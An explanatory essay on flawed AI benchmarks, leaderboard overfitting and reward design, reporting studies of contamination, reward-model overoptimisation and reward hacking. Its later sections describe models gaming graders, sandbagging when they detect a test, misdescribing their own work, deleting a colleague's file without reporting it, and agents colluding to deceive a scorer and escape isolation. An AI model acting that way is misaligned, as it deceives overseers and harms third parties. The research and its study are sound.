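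### How SWE-bench Verified worked

Each task comes from a problem reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and has to write a change that fixes the problem. The change is then run against two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second already passes and is run again to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model can't see the tests and gets credit only if its change passes all of them.

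A repair that looks good but fails the tests scores nothing, so the padding and flattery that can win votes on Chatbot Arena don't help. But tests written to check one programmer's repair may reject another programmer's equally good one. Many tasks in the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, had this fault. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the company kept 500, which it released in August 2024. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, writes that the scores became a regular part of launch posts, sales presentations and companies' plans for adopting AI.

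### Faulty tests

In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. To find out whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress, OpenAI reviewed the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent).

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
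|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on an unstated detail | 35.5% | The tests look for a function with a name that the task never mentions |
| Tests check for unrequested work | 18.8% | The task describes one bug, but the tests cover three |
| Other | 5.1% | |

Those 82 tasks make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. A model that repaired every bug correctly but failed all the faulty tasks would score 83.6 per cent, so the record of 80.9 per cent left little room for honest improvement.

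The fault rate among the other 362 tasks is probably lower, since OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model kept failing. For the same reason, the audit was poorly suited to finding tests that were too lenient, because a model passes those.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when test material gets into a model's training data. It can happen without any intent to cheat, because the 12 projects are public and developers train models on public code, which includes the repairs.

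OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Thirty-one tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, about as much as the record had risen in six months. This doesn't prove that memorization caused the rise, because earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

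OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task description. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have given them away, so another model checked the most serious cases for hints. The experiment is convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the test, but it doesn't show how many points each one gained. If all models had gained equally, their order would still be right.

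On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the test itself, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page.

### Scores on other tasks

If contamination inflates scores, models should do worse on unfamiliar tasks. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two older sets of short programming problems. It found a gap of 32 to 62.5 per cent between models' performance on the problems most and least similar to their training data. Exposure may not explain the whole gap, since common kinds of problem may also be easier.

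OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. When it had questioned models about Pro's tasks, it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete repair. But Ganhotra reports that the best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI found that about 30 per cent of those tasks were broken, and it withdrew the recommendation.

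If every broken task rejected correct work, a model with no knowledge of the hidden requirements could hardly score above 70 per cent. The score of 80.3 per cent therefore suggests that models remembered or guessed some of those requirements, or that some tests were too easy to pass.

Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* cites 2026 research showing that agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, can earn points on some benchmarks without completing the task. Hiding the answers from developers does not prevent this if an agent can access them during the test. The same problem arises when a score serves as the reward in training.

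### Climbing a leaderboard with random answers

Exact scores can leak a test's hidden answers. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied contests like those on Kaggle, where competitors submit lists of predictions and a public leaderboard scores them against answers the competitors can't see.

Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers, and a competitor who knows nothing about the subject submits random lists. Each list scores about 50 per cent, give or take 0.8 points. The competitor keeps the lists that scored above 50 per cent. These are right about 50.6 per cent of the time on average, so each gives a very faint hint about every hidden answer. The competitor then builds a final list by taking a majority vote of the kept lists on each question, which adds up the hints while largely cancelling out the random errors.

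| Random lists submitted | Expected leaderboard score of the final list | Expected score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.6% | 50% |
| 200 | 55.0% | 50% |
| 500 | 57.9% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 61.1% | 50% |

Blum and Hardt ran this attack in a simulated contest with 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which were used for the leaderboard. The leaderboard score improved greatly, but the final list did no better than chance on the other 8,000 answers. Rounding the scores helps little, since the attack works even with errors of 1/√n, where n is the number of answers used for the leaderboard. In this contest that is 1.6 percentage points, which is much larger than the error from Kaggle's rounding to five decimal places.

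Kaggle picks its winners with a separate set of answers, so the attack would have misled spectators without winning the prize. An AI benchmark with a single set of tasks has no such safeguard. A developer can also exploit chance differences without submitting random answers, by testing many versions of a model and keeping whichever scores best, as with private variants on Chatbot Arena.

### The Ladder

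Blum and Hardt's remedy is to reveal a new score only when it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and to round it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score. With a margin of 2 points and a previous best of 70 per cent, a submission that scores 71.5 leaves the displayed score at 70, while one that scores 72.6 changes it to 72.

The random attack soon stops making progress under this rule. The displayed score for the first list will usually be 50 per cent. A later random list has about a 1-in-175 chance of scoring above 52 and changing the display. The next change needs a score above 54, which a random list reaches about once in five million tries. After a thousand lists, the displayed score is therefore about 52 per cent instead of 61, and the competitor has almost no hints to combine.

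The general guarantee concerns the leaderboard error, meaning the largest gap at any point in the contest between the displayed score and the true quality of the competitor's best submission so far. With k submissions, and a suitable margin, the Ladder keeps this error to

$$O\left(\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}\right)$$

where O means "up to a constant factor". With exact scores, the attack can push the error to the order of √(k/n). When n is 4,000, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies √(k/n) by ten but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 13 per cent.

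The proof works by counting the leaderboard's possible replies. With a margin of 2 points, the displayed score can improve only about 50 times, no matter how many submissions the competitor makes. A short record of when the score improved, and to what, is enough to reconstruct everything the competitor has learned from the leaderboard. This limits how many different submissions the competitor could make in response, and a large enough hidden test set will score all of them accurately with high probability.

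The guarantee is too loose to be much use for small tests. For 500 tasks and 100 submissions, the expression inside the O is about 0.28, or 28 percentage points, before allowing for the constant. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, added randomness to the method and improved the rate from 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4, so halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many answers instead of eight.

The rule also withholds real information, since a competitor who improves by less than the margin gets no credit. In practice, the loss may be small. Blum and Hardt applied a version that sets its own margin to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest. Among the top ten, only places between fifth and eighth changed, and the differences weren't statistically significant. The original contest had shown little sign of overfitting, so this tested how much information the Ladder loses when there is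 little overfitting to prevent.

Competitors can weaken the Ladder's protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of hidden answers needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also wouldn't have protected SWE-bench Verified, because its answers leaked through public code rather than through scores.

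### When the order survives

Hardt has since argued in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that researchers expect the wrong thing from benchmarks. He writes that model rankings often hold up on new data even though the scores don't.

His main evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers competed on throughout the 2010s. Koyejo recounts that when Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Other researchers built a deliberately different dataset, ImageNot, from noisy web data, trained the leading ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and found the same ranking. ImageNet was therefore usually a good guide to which of two designs was better, even though its accuracy figures overstated how well they would perform on new images.

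Hardt doesn't think this stability carries over automatically to language models. Everyone in the ImageNet contests trained on the same data, but language models are trained on different and often secret data, so a worse model may score higher because it was better prepared for the test. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt now thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

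One possible fix is to give every model the same preparation. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first without extra training and then after training every model on the same practice material for each benchmark. They measured how well the benchmarks' rankings agreed using Kendall's τ, the statistic Koltun and Hafner used for the h-index.

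| Comparison | Models as released (τ) | After equal preparation (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| One question-answering benchmark (NQ-Open) with all others | 0.23 | 0.74 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.52 means that two benchmarks put about 76 per cent of model pairs in the same order, and a τ of 0.76 means 88 per cent. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

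This supports Hardt's explanation that unequal preparation scrambles the rankings. Giving every model the same training before the test also improves the incentive, because a developer gains less from preparing its own model for it. However, the models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice. Whether the method would work for coding agents is unknown, and a tester can't use it on a model that the developer won't let outsiders train. The method also measures what a model could do after further training, which is of limited interest to a customer who will use the model without it.

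### Who pays for a good test

Funding that depends on benchmark scores affects how much developers spend on raising them. Chan's (2026) National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation*, examines the subject through the economics of funding. Frankel and Kartik's point about competing colleges probably applies to investors too, because an investor who underweighted benchmark scores would risk losing good companies to rivals.

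*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) formally models scores as public signals of an AI model's quality, whose precision depends on how valid the benchmark is. Making a valid benchmark takes scarce expert labour, and everyone who reads the results benefits, so private companies spend less on it than would be best for society. As more money depends on the scores, companies also have more reason to influence the design of the tests. One author is the chief economist of micro1, which supplies human experts to AI developers, and so has an interest in the conclusion that expert evaluators are undervalued.

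SWE-bench Verified fits part of this account. Once models could solve the easy tasks, only the hard ones showed differences between models, and more than half of the hard tasks that OpenAI examined were faulty.

### What each remedy hides

Keeping the tasks secret is the most direct protection against contamination, but it prevents outsiders from finding faulty tests. Because SWE-bench's tests were public, anyone could have discovered that one of its tasks required an unstated function name. With a secret benchmark, readers depend on the owner to look for such faults and admit them.

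It also matters who keeps the test secret. Ganhotra gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement, which reported a score of 73.1 per cent on an internal coding benchmark, against 68.5 for the previous model. It gave no results for other companies' models and didn't describe the tasks. An internal benchmark is hidden from customers and competitors but not from the company with the most to gain from a high score. An independent tester is a better keeper of the test, though a company that runs its own model can still see the questions, as on Chatbot Arena.

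Replacing the tasks regularly limits how long a leak can distort scores. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects programming problems by date, so a tester can choose ones that appeared after a model's training ended. The owner can publish each set after retiring it, so outsiders can eventually check the marking. But scores from different periods aren't directly comparable. If a new model scores 70 per cent on this month's tasks and an old one scored 65 on last year's, the gap may only mean that the new tasks are easier. To compare the models, the tester has to run both on the same set. Fresh sets also tend to be small. With 100 tasks, the difference between two models that score around 78 per cent has a standard error of up to about 6 points, as large as SWE-bench Verified's final six-month gain.

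Ganhotra proposes publishing an audit trail with every leaderboard. It would report how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed, what unstated details the tests require, what the owner did to limit leaks, and how uncertain the scores remain. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would give a second score for those alone.

Most of this poses no security risk, but a list of unstated requirements would tell developers how to pass the faulty tasks. *The Benchmark Ceiling* makes a useful distinction between revealing the procedure, which makes the owner accountable, and revealing live tasks, which can speed up contamination. This concern no longer applies once a benchmark has been withdrawn. OpenAI reported its overall findings on SWE-bench Verified and Pro but, according to Ganhotra, not its verdict on each task. Publishing those verdicts now would let outsiders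 recalculate old scores without the broken tasks, and seems unlikely to do harm.

### One model, two scores

Even a sound and secret test gives a misleading number if readers don't know how the tester ran it. A model takes a coding or reasoning test through a surrounding program, often called a scaffold, that supplies the tasks and tools and may limit time and cost. Epoch AI substantially upgraded its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so models tested after the change had a better scaffold than those tested before it. In the same month, the benchmark's maintainers ran the current models through the same agent program. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed this because the results didn't come from the models' developers.

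The setup used to run a model can change its score considerably. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test that humans could solve completely when it appeared in March 2026, while the best AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79 per cent on the standard setup. Astra is therefore 21 points ahead of Fable or almost 9 points behind it, depending on which Astra score a reader sees.

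Astra's higher score shows what the model can achieve with suitable equipment, which matters to customers who can build the same equipment. Its lower score is the fairer basis for a ranking, because the other models were tested under the same conditions. A developer who is allowed to quote either score without stating its conditions will naturally quote the higher one.

A score should also come with the cost of the run and the exact version of the model. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) cites reports that companies have spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to reach top scores on ARC-AGI tests, far more than most customers could spend on a similar problem. The case of Llama 4 Maverick showed why the version matters. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 team "used different models for different benchmarks".

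## Reward design in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, training reinforces whatever raises the reward, so gaming can arise without anyone deciding to do it. A good reward therefore has to show which actions helped and be highest for the behaviour the designer wants.

### Paying for progress

A reward given only at the end gives a learner little information. Suppose a robot has to pass 20 junctions, each with one correct exit out of four, and a wrong turn ends the attempt. A robot that chooses at random succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. Every other attempt scores zero, whether it fails at the first junction or the last. If the designer also rewards each correct turn, a robot that remembers the result of every turn will fail at most 60 times before it gets through.

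Adding rewards for progress is called shaping, and it can produce unintended behaviour. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and steer it to a goal. At first they rewarded the program for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. It learned to ride in circles near the start, because it earned reward for half of each lap and lost none during the other half.

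Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward and showed how to avoid them. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher the closer the state is to the goal. When the learner moves from state s to state s′, the designer adds

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

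to the ordinary reward. Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The theorem states that this addition leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks. (A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.)

To see why, add up the extra rewards over a journey of T steps, discounting each one. Every potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave

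$$\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first term disappears if the potential is zero at the goal, or if the episode never ends and γ^T goes to zero. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the learner started.

A learner starts five steps from a goal worth 10 points. Naive shaping gives 1 point for each step closer and nothing for a step back, so the learner earns 1 point each time it steps forward and back again. If shaping instead uses a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal, then without discounting the learner earns 1 point for the step forward and loses 1 for the step back, so the loop earns nothing. The next table uses a discount factor of 0.99 and assumes each behaviour continues indefinitely unless it reaches the goal.

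| Behaviour | Reward from the goal | Naive shaping | Total | Potential-based shaping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 9.6 | 4.9 | 14.5 | 5.0 | 14.6 |
| Step forward and back forever | 0 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Under naive shaping, the best policy is to go back and forth forever. Under the theorem's form, all three behaviours earn the same 5 points from shaping, and only the goal separates them. (With discounting, a loop does earn about 0.1 points, but so does standing still for two steps.)

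Ng and colleagues also proved that any other addition, apart from rescaling the original reward, could change the best policy in some environment, so a designer who uses one needs to know more about the task. The bicycle's reward was an addition of this kind.

Here a metric can become more informative without changing the incentive, which was not possible with the margin of victory in college football. However, the theorem does not cover how quickly the learner improves, and a badly chosen potential can slow learning by steering the learner towards the wrong states. The ideal potential is the most reward obtainable from each state. With that potential, the best action always earns zero on average and any worse action earns less, so the learner finds out at once whether it chose well. But a designer who already knew those values would have little need to train a learner.

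Many rewards lead to the same best policy, so an observer can't tell from a perfect cyclist's riding which reward produced it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by identifying every change to the reward that leaves the best policies unchanged.

### Reward models

The theorem also assumes that the original reward was right. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer to a letter-writing request, so developers of language models usually train a reward model instead. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward for the language model.

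In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when answers are optimised too strongly against a reward model's predictions of human judgements. Checking every stage with human judges would have taken an enormous number of comparisons, so they used one "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on its judgements and then optimised answers against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. They call this overoptimisation, and it occurred both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n, a simpler method that generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

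For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where d measures how far the language model's answers have moved from where they started. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast the proxy's errors eat into the gain. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a small reduction in β can move the peak a long way.

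The fall in quality must come from what Manheim and Garrabrant call the extremal effect, in which the scores are least accurate for the answers that optimisation favours. Their regressional effect can't explain it, because selecting answers whose high scores are partly luck would only make the gains in quality smaller than the rise in scores.

In a made-up example, the true quality of ordinary answers follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A reward model scores 999 answers in 1,000 perfectly, but the remaining one is an exploit with a true quality of −3 and a score of 5. The model still ranks about 99.8 per cent of pairs correctly.

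| Answers generated (n) | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | −0.7 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | −3.0 |

With 10 answers the exploit rarely turns up. With 10,000 it always does, and always wins.

Gao and colleagues used a reward model as their gold standard, so their curves show how a proxy departs from another model rather than from people's judgements. They could describe how α and β changed with the size of the proxy. The effect of collecting more comparisons was less clear, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that they found no explicit law for it.

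Dropping the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found the same rise and fall, with a curve of the same form, in methods that train the language model directly on people's preferences. GPT-4 was the judge. Correcting for answer length, much as Chatbot Arena does in its style control, did not fix the problem and might have made it worse.

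### Accurate but slow to teach

Developers compare reward models mostly by accuracy, the share of pairs of answers they rank correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that the most accurate reward model can still be poor for training a language model. Training also depends on how much the reward model's scores vary across the answers the language model currently gives. If those answers all receive nearly the same score, training has almost no basis for favouring one over another.

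Consider a language model that gives three possible answers equally often, and two reward models that score them.

| Answer | True quality | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Bad | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Reward A ranks all three pairs of answers correctly, while reward B gets one wrong. Policy gradient, the standard training method, changes an answer's probability at each step in proportion to how far its score is from the average. That distance is never more than 0.01 under A, but it is 0.63 for the bad answer under B. By calculation, the first steps raise true quality 45 times as fast with B as with A.

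B works better only in the short run. With enough training, B would lead the language model to the middling answer and A to the best one. A designer could also fix this example by multiplying A's scores by 50, but in practice that would magnify any random errors in the scores too.

Razin and colleagues prove more generally that when a reward model's scores vary little, both those scores and the true reward rise slowly, however accurate the reward model is. Their experiments, on language models of up to 8 billion parameters, agreed with the theory. Even a perfectly accurate reward model could perform worse than less accurate ones if its scores varied too little.

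A second result may matter more to developers. The same reward model can suit one language model and not another, because the variation in its rewards depends on which answers the language model gives. A weak model that writes only poor answers needs a reward model that can tell poor answers from terrible ones, but that distinction doesn't help a strong model. A benchmark that ranks reward models by accuracy, without considering the model they will train, therefore leaves out part of what a developer wants to know.

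### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

On 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are informative because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

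OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and the tests it ran before the launch missed the problem. Automatic evaluations and a trial with a small group of users gave good results, but asking users what they like is a poor way to detect a model that has become too good at pleasing them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway. Because the update combined several changes, nobody outside the company can say how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

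### Following the grader

A reward can also produce the right behaviour in a fragile way. If a grader rewards honesty during training, a model may write honest reports because it has learned to be honest, or because it has learned to do whatever the grader rewards. Both lead to the same behaviour until the grader rewards something the developer doesn't want.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To change those beliefs, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, articles and training manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one thing and the developer or users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.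 If each copy then does what its own grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader rather than the developer or users.

Putting the information in documents rather than the prompt makes the model less likely to recognise a test and act accordingly. The design also makes the grader's preferences conflict with someone else's, because a model that learns only that graders like a certain coding style might reasonably infer that users like it too. In early experiments without the conflict, this confusion spoiled the measurements. With the conflict, the method correctly identified whether the researchers had deliberately trained a model to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership.

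The models tested were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to either keep an explicit promise to be honest or break it to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
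|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the columns grew from 16 percentage points for the early version to 78 for the late one. The documents about doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by almost 70.

The same trend appeared with preferences that have no moral weight, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between users and developers and left out the grader, so it is unlikely that later versions had simply become more responsive to documents in general.

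The strength of the trend varied between tasks, however, and all of them involved coding, so the results may not carry over to ordinary conversation. Both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises, perhaps because they all discussed honesty so much. Højmark and colleagues also acknowledge that an unnoticed difference between the documents could have favoured one side. OpenAI's released models also go through further training that these versions did not.

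A separate experiment used a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that had been trained to cheat on tests. This version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Learning one way to beat a grader seems to have made the model more responsive to graders generally.

If models commonly learn to do what the grader rewards, alignment tests are less informative. Such a model will do well on an honesty test because it is being graded, and its score won't predict its behaviour when ungraded. Adding more training tasks may not help either, as long as the model still correctly predicts what each grader rewards.

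### Why training might favour it

More varied tasks could increase reward-seeking. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

Suppose a model has a trick that works in only one environment, where it uses the trick 1 per cent of the time. In every environment, it also uses a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards 0.01 per cent of the time. Both earn the same reward when used, but training reinforces the trick in one environment and the general strategy in all of them. With 10 environments, the trick gets about ten times as much reinforcement as the general strategy. With 100 they get about the same amount, and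 with 1,000 the general strategy gets about ten times as much. Each success makes a strategy more common, and so more likely to succeed again, so the one that is reinforced more early on tends to become dominant.

A general strategy that starts out k times rarer than a competing strategy needs about k environments to catch up. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, similarly found that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even when it is initially very rare. In that model, the boundary between where reward-seeking becomes dominant and where it doesn't is close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

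Real training differs in other ways too. A specific trick may earn more reward than the general strategy, or tricks may carry over between similar environments. Still, the prediction is awkward because developers normally use varied training to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks. It also suggests that the model's habits before reinforcement learning matter a great deal. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* develops this point with its own model.

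### How often models cheat

Reward hacking usually means behaviour that scores highly under an imperfect reward but that the designer would have wanted to score low. A coding model, for example, might edit the test files or write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. The US standards institute NIST (2025) points out that loopholes in a test also make comparisons unfair, because they penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

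In early December 2026 several outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of 17 benchmarks from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety. Its reward-hacking benchmark gives agents ordinary tasks and measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

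| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The benchmark compares models with one another and doesn't track a decline in cheating over time, although Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its order relative to the models just above it is uncertain, but its gap to Grok is clear. Gray Swan keeps the test items private and pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to developers.

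A low score could mean that a model has stopped cheating or that it has become better at recognising tests. peralice (2026) investigated this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* using a honeypot, a task that contains a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent.

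This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. On peralice's wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 per cent, whereas Gray Swan had them both at 4.1 per cent. Cheating rates evidently depend a lot on which opportunities to cheat the tester provides. peralice also read the solutions closely and found that Fable had misdescribed some of them, with numbers that differed from those in its code. A grader who relied on the descriptions would have counted those runs as honest.

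### Comparing the remedies

Designers have three main ways to keep a flawed reward from doing damage: limiting how strongly training optimizes for it, combining several rewards, or checking the results with something that isn't part of the reward. The example of the reward model that misjudges one answer in 1,000 roughly shows how much each can help. The figures are for 1,000 candidate answers, except where the remedy is to generate fewer.

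| Remedy | Average true quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| None | −0.7 |
| Stop at 70 answers | 2.0 |
| Use the lower of two reward models' scores, with unrelated errors | 3.2 |
| The same, when half of the exploits fool both | 0.8 |
| Separate check that catches 90% of exploits | 2.6 |
| Perfect reward model | 3.2 |

Limiting optimisation is the simplest approach. A developer can stop training early or subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Like underweighting a metric, this gives up some real improvement to avoid the worst errors. In the example, 70 is about the best place to stop, and stopping there still gives up more than a third of the possible gain. The developer also needs some independent measure of quality to find where quality peaks, because the proxy score keeps rising past that point.

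Combining two reward models works very well if their errors are unrelated, because only one answer in a million then exploits both. But models trained on the same people's comparisons will probably share many errors, and most of the benefit disappears when only half of the exploits overlap. The way the rewards are combined matters too. OpenAI added thumbs ratings as an extra reward, which diluted the one that was working. A second reward helps most when it penalises a specific fault of the first, as the calibrated rewards for stated confidence do.

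Checks outside the reward have a mixed record of detecting cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hidden tests added very little to detection on programming problems, while a language model judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids the harder, ambiguous cases by planting shortcuts that leave a detectable trace, so that a program can identify the cheating automatically. This gives reliable counts for the planted shortcuts, though a model may find others.

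Developers have reasons to keep some monitoring signals out of the reward altogether, since training on a signal can make it less informative.

Detecting cheating may not be enough when agents work together. Faisal reports that during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, also broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

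*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent did. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70 per cent among agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent among those who had earlier seen an empty record.

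Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop agents from cheating. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34 per cent still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. A rejected submission still shows other agents how the cheat works, so a designer who lets agents learn from one another's work may have to remove rejected cheats from the shared record as well as refuse to reward them.
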